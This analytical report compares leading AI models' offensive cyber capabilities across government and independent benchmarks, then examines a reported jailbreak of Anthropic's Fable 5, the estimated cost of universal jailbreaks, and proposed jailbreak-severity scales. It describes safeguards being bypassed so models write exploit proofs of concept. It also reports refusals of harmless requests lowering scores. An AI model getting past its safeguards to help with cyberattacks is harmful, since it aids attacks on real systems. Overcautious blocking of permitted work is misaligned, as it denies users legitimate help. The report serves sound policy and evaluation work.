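The other reason people believed the models were equally capable was that the tests were saturated. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores can no longer be used to rank them. The maximum may be below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes that make them impossible.

By May, AISI's narrow tasks were almost too easy to distinguish the two models. The institute uses them to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. Without that limit, both models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate the estimate.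 The models may still differ a great deal in ability, but these tasks are too easy to measure the difference.

Harder tests of exploitation came out in May. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed with the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known and repaired flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It awards partial credit for 16 intermediate achievements. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard reached that level, on 2 flaws and with the help of special software built around it. If the two models were equally able, a split this uneven would occur by chance only a few times in a million.

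Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models but gave the transcripts to ExploitBench's creators, who verified them. On a second new test, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws, each within two hours, and Opus 4.6 did so for 15. Researchers at four universities and institutes led ExploitGym, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

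### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI, an independent research group, published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department's directive. The analysis combined results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single score for each model. Methods of this kind estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, by finding the values that best explain the published scores. They can therefore compare two models that took only some of the same tests.

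Epoch then drew a trend line through the scores of leading models since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of it each new model was:

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | about 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 3 | 1 to 5 |

Both models appeared in April, so the difference amounts to roughly four months of ordinary progress. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5 on the same index. Epoch concluded that people who had called the two models equal weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about that earlier checkpoint.

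The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, which leaves the size of the gap very uncertain. It would be hard to rule out either a lead of one month or a lead of ten. The overlap does not show that the models were equal, particularly as both estimates depend on the same trend line and many of the same benchmarks.

The index also depends on the quality of the scores behind it. Some came from AISI or public leaderboards, but others came from the developers' own reports, including results on OpenAI's internal exercises. Some benchmarks count only a model's first attempt, while others count the best of 8, 12 or 16. Epoch also had to estimate the highest achievable score on two tests that contain impossible or unclear tasks. For ExploitGym it chose 65%, and it found that any figure of 50% or more led to similar results. Epoch left out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, which puts the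 model at a disadvantage, because AISI had not published the average number of steps it completed there.

Despite these weaknesses, the index is better evidence than the runs on The Last Ones. It draws on hundreds of separate tasks, and much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from newer benchmarks, on which models' scores could still differ.

### Finding flaws

An attacker has to find a weakness before exploiting it, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses. The available evidence comes mostly from real-world use. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview.

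The increase does not show how much of the work required Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were searching much harder than before. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program.

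Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, offers a better test because its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over the code before Mythos Preview was used on it. The new model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is a single, unusually well-checked program, and Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers.

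XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, compared the two models on its benchmark. The odds of finding a vulnerability were nearly 11 to 1 for Mythos Preview and about 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. As success rates, these are about 92% and 88%, which look much closer. XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. An attacker with a fixed budget might reasonably have preferred GPT-5.5.

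Epoch still judged Mythos Preview better at avoiding false alarms and at telling which flaws were serious, both of which save human effort. But the gap here was smaller than in exploitation, and a larger budget could close at least some of it.

Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 could match what Fable 5 had done in the disputed jailbreak, which was mostly to find vulnerabilities. The public evidence makes this claim quite plausible for finding vulnerabilities. It gives less support to a general claim that GPT-5.5 could match Fable 5's underlying model at exploiting them, although a particular exploit may be easy enough for both.

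### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The security company Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios that a model has to complete from start to finish. Several developers have published scores on it, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch that the scores Epoch collected were comparable between companies. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which appeared after Epoch's analysis.

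| Model | Developer | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 28% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |

The benchmark had 11 scenarios when Irregular tested Sol, so a model that always succeeded at one scenario instead of always failing it would score about nine percentage points higher. Mythos 5's leads over Sol and Mythos Preview are both smaller than that. The table is some evidence that Mythos 5 was the strongest of the three, but the margin could easily come from the choice of scenarios.

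The two scores of zero, for Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro, are more informative. Neither model completed any scenario. The benchmark gives no credit for partial progress, so both models may have been able to do many of the individual steps, but neither was comparable to Mythos 5. If officials were worried about models that can carry out a long attack alone, they had a good reason to leave these two on the market. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so its score doesn't show how capable Google's later models are.

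Sol's relative capability is harder to judge because the comparisons seem to conflict. Irregular found Sol only "slightly stronger" than GPT-5.5. OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while generating about a third as much text. If Sol was close to both models, it may seem that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview must have been close to each other.

How similar the models look depends partly on which of Irregular's tests are used. On the shorter exercises, Sol and GPT-5.5 scored 98% and 100% in simulated network attacks, and 91% and 92% in finding and exploiting flaws, which left Sol little room to improve. Irregular's newest benchmark, FrontierCyber, is much harder. It tests models against real, current products with no planted flaws, and Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges. A test this hard can also make models look alike, because any two that fail nearly everything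 get similar scores. The 11 long scenarios fell between these extremes, and Sol solved 7 of them at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved.

Sol could also be close to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview without those two being close to each other. If Sol is slightly better than GPT-5.5 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, the two small gaps can add up to a noticeable one.

FrontierCyber suggests that GPT-5.5 was already strong at finding flaws. Sol discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database system and several current mobile phones, but GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws in the evaluation. Irregular therefore did not think Sol had crossed a new threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), however, called the GPT-5.6 models a "meaningful step up" in cyber capability. The comparisons with Mythos Preview support the "Mythos-like"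 label that Axios' source gave Sol, but Irregular's results make it less obvious that GPT-5.5 and Sol should have been treated differently.

### Later results on one scale

In July, AISI published a chart of models' progress through The Last Ones. Each line was based on up to ten runs, all with the same processing limit. The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* that GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Mythos 5, and that both nearly completed the simulation on average. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

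The chart is the most direct public comparison of the two models by a government tester, but it covers only one simulation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats results from ranges as weaker evidence than results from narrow tasks, because AISI has so few ranges. A model can also stall on a range either because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

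Anthropic's model has a slight edge in exploitation. Penligent, a security vendor that reviewed the published results, considered Mythos 5 the leader on the clearest public benchmark of full exploitation. It also pointed out that no independent tester had run the same full set of tests on Sol and Mythos 5 with the same tools and budgets.

The American and British governments came close to doing so that month. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a Chinese model with the leading American ones, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. The most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 steps in The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation. Four closed models had by then finished the simulation at least once. The best two had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, a difference that is not statistically significant (Fisher's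 test, p = 1.0).

On ExploitBench, the leading American models reached the highest level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Their average score was 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In May, Mythos Preview had been alone at that level, with the runner-up reaching it on only 2 flaws. An average of 20 suggests that at least one other model had closed much of the gap within two months, far sooner than the six to 18 months Anthropic had expected. But an average across companies doesn't show which company was ahead, and comparing their treatment requires that information.

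By December, the Last Ones had become too easy for the newest models. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route through the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported 11 successful runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A set-up error made the task easier by giving the models more access to the internal network than AISI intended, though they still had no login details.

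The difference between Astra and Sol is clear even from a dozen runs. These runs can't be used to compare companies, though, because AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. It expects to test other developers' models in future.

### Which pairs were comparable

| Pair | Date in 2026 | Skill | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview | Early May | Expert tasks and a 32-step simulated attack | Comparable, on tests that could detect only a large gap |
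| GPT-5.5 and the partners' Mythos Preview | May and June | Exploitation | Mythos Preview ahead |
| GPT-5.5 and the partners' Mythos Preview | May and June | Finding flaws | Roughly comparable, depending on budget |
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Exploitation | Mythos 5 ahead |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview | Late June | Exploitation and long scenarios | Comparable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 | Late June and July | Long simulated attacks | Close, with the order depending on the test |
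| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Attack on a better-defended network | GPT-6 Astra far ahead |
| GPT-6 Astra and other developers' newest models | December | Attack on a better-defended network | No common test |

The judgement on GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 is partly indirect, because it rests on Epoch's comparison of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview and Anthropic's own finding that Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview. It applies to Fable 5 only with safeguards removed. On 12 June, officials therefore had grounds to treat Anthropic's new models as more capable than GPT-5.5 at exploiting vulnerabilities, but much less reason to distinguish between them at finding vulnerabilities. Two weeks later, the government was restricting both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broadly similar abilities.

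## Do equally capable models pose equal risk once safeguards are counted?

Equally capable models can pose different risks, because safeguards and limits on who may use a model affect what attackers can get from it. A regulator trying to prevent cyberattacks should therefore compare models as deployed, with these protections in place. Capability scores still matter because they show how much an attacker could gain if every protection failed.

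### One model, two systems

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model deployed in two ways. Anthropic protected Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who could have it. Anyone could use Fable 5, so it needed other protection: training to decline dangerous requests, classifiers that screen each exchange, and later reviews of usage for signs of misuse. In a post on the classifiers, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

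- Prohibited use, such as ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems. Fable 5 should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 should block it until Anthropic has a better way to recognise them.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 allows much of this and blocks a large fraction.
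- Benign use, such as debugging and installing patches. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, someone who gets past a classifier may still reach only work that poses little danger. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model.

Such caution makes the product less capable than the underlying model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93%, but only 56% when testers counted its safeguards' refusals as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. That moved it from second place to 94th. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22% of tasks, including those its safeguards diverted to the older Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 passed 24%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December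 that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Those results describe what ordinary users get, but a regulator also needs to know how hard it is for attackers to get round refusals. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four deployed systems and estimated how much money an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

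| System | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyberattack alone |

FAR.AI published these figures four weeks after Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, so they are weak evidence of how well the model was protected on 12 June. A failed search also does not prove that a system is secure. Days later, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

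Whether the price deters an attack also depends on the attacker. A cost of $14,000 would deter many novices but not a foreign intelligence service. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources an attack would require, and to consider attackers from novices to advanced hacking groups.

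Weak safeguards pose less risk on a less capable model. No public account mentions a government restriction on Grok 4.5, whose safeguards were the cheapest of the four models' to break. Leaving it unrestricted would be inconsistent with the action against Fable 5 only if Grok 4.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Fable 5, which FAR.AI's test did not measure.

### The dispute over Amazon's finding

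Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who said Amazon's researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) gives a narrower account from people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the jailbreak let Fable 5 write proofs of concept. These show that a flaw can be exploited, and security teams often use them to understand and repair flaws.

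CyberScoop reported that officials believed foreign adversaries could get past the safeguards if American researchers could. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported David Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence.

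Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 people, many of them security specialists, signed an open letter arguing that other leading models had the same issue. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read Amazon's report. She is a useful outside witness, but Anthropic had given her the report, and most outsiders had not seen it.

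### Anthropic's retest

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest, could also reproduce Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit one flaw.

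If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no capability that wasn't already commercially available. The claim also fits the public evidence that GPT-5.5 was roughly level with Anthropic's models at finding flaws. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and published no success rates, so "could identify" may mean on the first attempt or on the fiftieth. The testers also knew which flaws they were looking for, and a model that starts with the right piece of code has a much easier task than one searching a large program.

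Anthropic concluded that the technique had opened up only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. That is hard to reconcile with its own categories, which list exploit development as high-risk and make no exception for exploits that other models can write. If the demonstration counts as an exploit, a safeguard let through something it was meant to block, even though this may have given attackers nothing new.

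The repair is also narrow, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the new classifier blocks, and it was one of the models that could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a user may still get much the same help. The classifier mainly restricts access to capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks.

Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's high opinion of the old and new safeguards. Officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Some later accounts overstate what CAISI endorsed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI had verified the new classifier's 99% success rate against Amazon's technique, but Anthropic attributed only the general verdict to CAISI.

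### The case for caution with a stronger model

The retest covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials also had to consider what someone else might obtain by the same route. Three quantities help to separate these questions:

- *B* is what attackers can already do with available tools.
- *R* is what they can do with the jailbroken system.
- *C* is what the underlying model can do with no safeguards at all.

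The jailbreak adds *R* − *B*, or nothing if *R* is no greater than *B*. Because *R* can never exceed *C*, even a complete failure of a model's safeguards adds little if its *C* is barely above *B*. Fable 5's underlying model was better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, so a failure of its safeguards could add more. Anthropic's retest suggests that *R* was no higher than *B* in the reported cases, but it could not show how far *R* might rise if someone improved the technique.

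Testers at Britain's AISI had also got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. The existence of a jailbreak therefore cannot justify acting against only Fable 5. It would also be a poor test for withdrawing models, because every model would eventually fail it. Resilient Cyber explains that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A safety argument for treating Fable 5 differently has to rest on its higher *C*.

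That argument supports a short restriction while testers find out how broadly a jailbreak works. On 12 June, Fable 5 had been public for three days and officials had little evidence. The argument weakens as testers try to extend the technique and fail. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June.

The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 gives much less support to the ban on Mythos 5, whose vetted partners already had the less protected version. A fully jailbroken Fable 5 would be close to a Mythos 5 that anyone could use, which may be why officials dealt with the two together. A leak from the partner programme would have been a better reason to ban Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentioned a report that a Chinese group had accessed Anthropic's model. If that model was Mythos 5, officials had grounds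 to doubt the access controls that were its main protection.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is when they argued about the June finding. In early July, Anthropic published a draft measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so if the multiple were three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

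An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | It adds nothing | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many unrelated tasks |
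| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak that any beginner can use may produce nothing useful to a competent hacker. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the parts that work.

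If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level. The assessor may raise this level, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer cannot repair it soon, but may never lower it.

The floor prevents an assessor from quietly lowering the level of a favoured company's jailbreak after scoring. But an assessor could still treat companies unequally by raising the level of one company's jailbreak and not that of a similar one. Anthropic's draft is also unclear about whether anyone can raise the level of a jailbreak that scored zero on capability gain.

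The June finding's score depends almost entirely on the zero rule. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak trivial, which would mean a high score for ease. If Anthropic's retest is right, the capability gain is zero and the ease score doesn't count. If the technique could have reached abilities that no other model offered, the gain is above zero and the jailbreak's ease makes the finding much more serious. The two sides would still have disagreed, but about whether the jailbreak added capability, which testers can measure.

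Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021, to show that a jailbreak's severity depends partly on what existing tools can already do. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero, because every scanner already detects it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the examples at the ends of the scale: a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

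### Two identical models released in turn

A moving baseline complicates equal treatment, as the following invented case illustrates. The scores are the author's own, based on Anthropic's draft rules.

Two developers build identical models, Cedar and Maple, with identical safeguards. Cedar goes on sale in March and Maple in June. The same public jailbreak makes both models give expert-level help with many kinds of attack. No other tool can give this help in March, but by June people can already get it from Cedar because its developer has not fixed the flaw.

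| | Cedar, rated in March | Maple, rated in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Other three axes | Full scores | Not scored |
| Level | CJS-4 | CJS-0 |

If the models had come out in the opposite order, the ratings would have swapped. Nothing about either model explains the difference.

The scores measure how much harm each model adds to what attackers can already do. Suppose that attackers can do 100 units of harm with either model and none without one. Cedar, released first, adds 100 units and Maple adds none, so blocking Maple in June would prevent no harm and would deprive its legitimate users of a product. But if the government rates both models on the same day in July, both would be CJS-0, because removing either one would leave attackers with the other. Withdrawing both would still prevent all 100 units.

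The Shapley value, game theory's standard way to divide up a joint effect like this, averages what each participant adds over every possible order of arrival. Here that gives each model (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50, so identical models get identical scores. The score is a fair share of responsibility, but it does not measure the effect of withdrawing one model, which a regulator needs to know in an emergency.

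The second model usually adds some risk. If Cedar's developer repairs the fault or bans an attacker's account, the attacker can still use Maple. FAR.AI similarly argues that attackers refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends on whichever available powerful model has the weakest safeguards.

The difference between Cedar and Maple is a fair guide to urgency, since officials with limited time should deal first with a jailbreak that gives attackers something new. But it should not determine what safeguards each developer must maintain. If it did, a company would escape a duty by releasing second, and one badly protected release would lower the rating of every later jailbreak. Models with the same capability should have to meet the same safeguard standard whatever their release date. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard of this kind, built from defences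 that developers already use.

Release order also cannot justify a lasting difference in restrictions. If the government withdrew Cedar in March and then let Maple go on sale in June with the same fault, releasing Cedar again would give attackers nothing new. The government would have to release Cedar or restrict Maple too.

### A scale written by the companies it covers

Techzine described Anthropic as trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. A Resilient Cyber article compared the arrangement to software vendors scoring the flaws in their own products, and preferred an independent host such as OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of the OWASP project, so he has a stake in the choice, and Anthropic has representatives there too.

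The zero rule helped Anthropic's case in June, when the company was arguing that older models could do the same thing. But a moving baseline generally disadvantages the company with the most capable model, because only that model's jailbreaks can unlock abilities found nowhere else. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 was the most capable model, so if it had wanted a scale to protect itself, it might have left capability gain out.

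The government also took part in the work. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, relaying a Politico report, said that the White House and Anthropic began drafting shared criteria for jailbreaks while the export controls were still in force. Official involvement makes the result less of a company document, but Anthropic, unlike its competitors, was negotiating over its own banned products at the time.

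Who controls the scoring may matter more than who wrote the scoring method. The result depends heavily on the score for capability gain, which a developer can lower by finding another model that does the same task. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Because the measurements are so uncertain, an independent tester should check the developer's comparison.

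For years, US agencies decided which software flaws to repair first largely by their score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which inspired Anthropic's proposal. Resilient Cyber writes that the government has since replaced that policy because the score didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected system. A jailbreak score can mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

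### Rival and later standards

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, the main successor to Anthropic's draft. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four factors, which are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the framework.

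The Forum kept the moving baseline and defined the top of the scale more clearly. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards. A zero means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, although the Forum warns developers to handle it through their ordinary procedures. More developers now support the approach, which answers the complaint that one company wrote it, but all of them make models that it would rate.

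Two other proposals would change who does the rating or what counts:

| Scheme | Who drafted it | What it measures | Effect if a rival model already offers the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Anthropic, with partners | Gain, breadth, ease of use, ease of discovery | Score falls to zero |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework | Frontier Model Forum | Much the same four factors | Capability gain falls to zero |
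| CNAS proposal | A think tank | Universality, depth, what it unlocks, how widely it spreads | Lower rating for what it unlocks |
| 0DIN's score | A bug-bounty programme | Vendors and models affected, range of subjects, quality of output | None |

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry, and match the response to its severity, from a patch up to cutting off public access. Under this process, the agencies would have tested GPT-5.5 alongside Fable 5 in June before the government decided what to do about either. In CNAS's scheme, "depth" means whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange and into long, independent work by the model. Anthropic's four axes do not measure this separately.

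0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* avoids the problem of release order. Its formula gives a quarter of the weight to the share of vendors a technique affects and does not account for existing tools. Cedar and Maple would share one score, which would be higher if the technique worked on both. But a technique that extracts useless material from every model could outrank one that extracts something dangerous from a single model.

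Anthropic has begun to describe jailbreaks in terms of severity. In September, it reported in the document accompanying Fable 5.1's release that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" and had widened the safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. Kumari reported in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test its own framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings.

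## How can a regulator compare different developers' models on the same measures?

A regulator can compare two developers' models fairly if it fixes the conditions of the test before it sees any scores, then holds both models to them. AISI and CAISI already follow parts of such a procedure, and a European Union code contains others. The steps run in this order because each one narrows the choices left for the next:

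1. Fix the harm. Officials state what the restriction should prevent and who they expect to cause it, such as criminals with little training who break into company networks.
2. Choose unsaturated tasks. The tasks should bear on that harm, and the best models should still fail some of them.
3. Fix the checkpoint. Testers record which version of each model they have, and check that customers will get the same one.
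4. Match elicitation and computing budget. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, including tools and prompts.
5. Test with safeguards on and off.
6. Report the uncertainty in each score and in the difference between them.
7. Apply the threshold.

Even when the threshold is already set, an official can pick tasks, model versions or budgets that put one company's model above it and a competitor's below.

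### Tasks, versions and safeguards

A model can match different competitors on different skills. The Chinese developer Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding benchmarks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Both statements may be true, since one concerns coding and the other an average of several fields. A regulator that hasn't decided which harm it wants to prevent could cite whichever comparison suited it.

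Public hacking tests quickly become too easy. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company considered such tests "useless". A regulator should therefore try out its tasks before relying on them, using models other than the two it wants to compare, because choosing tasks based on those two models' results could bias the comparison.

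The regulator also has to decide whether to score a single attempt or the best of several. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index differ on this. Suppose one model succeeds in 10% of attempts and another in 30%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 81% for the weaker model and 99.7% for the stronger, so the threefold difference in reliability almost disappears. It makes sense to score the best of 16 if an attacker can retry freely, and single attempts if a failure would raise the alarm.

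Regulators also need to be careful about which versions they compare, as the confusion over Mythos Preview's two checkpoints showed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its glossary, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, specifies that comparisons between models are between a single version of each. The Code also lists further training, new tools and more computing power during use as possible reasons to revise a risk assessment. A finding that two models are equal should lapse for the same reasons.

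"Safeguards off" can mean different things at different companies. UK AISI and CAISI disabled system-level safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, to compare American models with China's Kimi K3. But a developer may also have trained the model itself to refuse, and disabling the filters doesn't undo that training. The Code therefore tells developers to give evaluation teams the version with the fewest protections, such as a "helpful-only" version if one exists. If one company supplies such a version and another only removes its filters, the second company's model may refuse some tasks and look less capable than it is. Testers can limit the problem by counting refusals separately from failed attempts.

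The gap between scores with safeguards on and off also varies from model to model. It would probably be small for Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests, but it could be large for a heavily protected product such as Fable 5.

### Equal budgets and best efforts

Testers usually set a computing budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that this budget greatly affects the result. AISI estimated that the leading models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, until it had at least 30 million tokens. AISI concluded that a model's capability is a curve that depends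 on the token budget, and that a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound.

Two models' curves can cross, as in this invented example:

| Test conditions | Rowan | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| Same tools, 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 50% | 45% |
| Same tools, 50 million tokens per attempt | 60% | 75% |
| Each model with the tools and budget that suit it best | 79% | 76% |

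Rowan leads on a small budget and Hazel on a large one. Rowan leads again when the testers change their standard tools, which suited it badly. All three rows are accurate, but they measure different things.

Testing with equal budgets shows what an attacker with fixed resources would get from each model. It is easy to audit, and it gives higher scores to models that use tokens efficiently and work well with the testers' tools. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing, so a low budget also hides part of their lead. Best-effort testing shows the most that anyone has managed to get out of each model. It gives higher scores to models whose testers had the most time, money and specialist knowledge, and those testers are often the developer's own staff.

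A high score on a test of dangerous capability can lead to restrictions, so a company benefits if testers examine its model less thoroughly than a competitor's. It may also know of tools that would raise its model's score and have little reason to mention them. A regulator using the best-effort standard should therefore do the testing itself, spend similar effort on each model, and record where it stopped.

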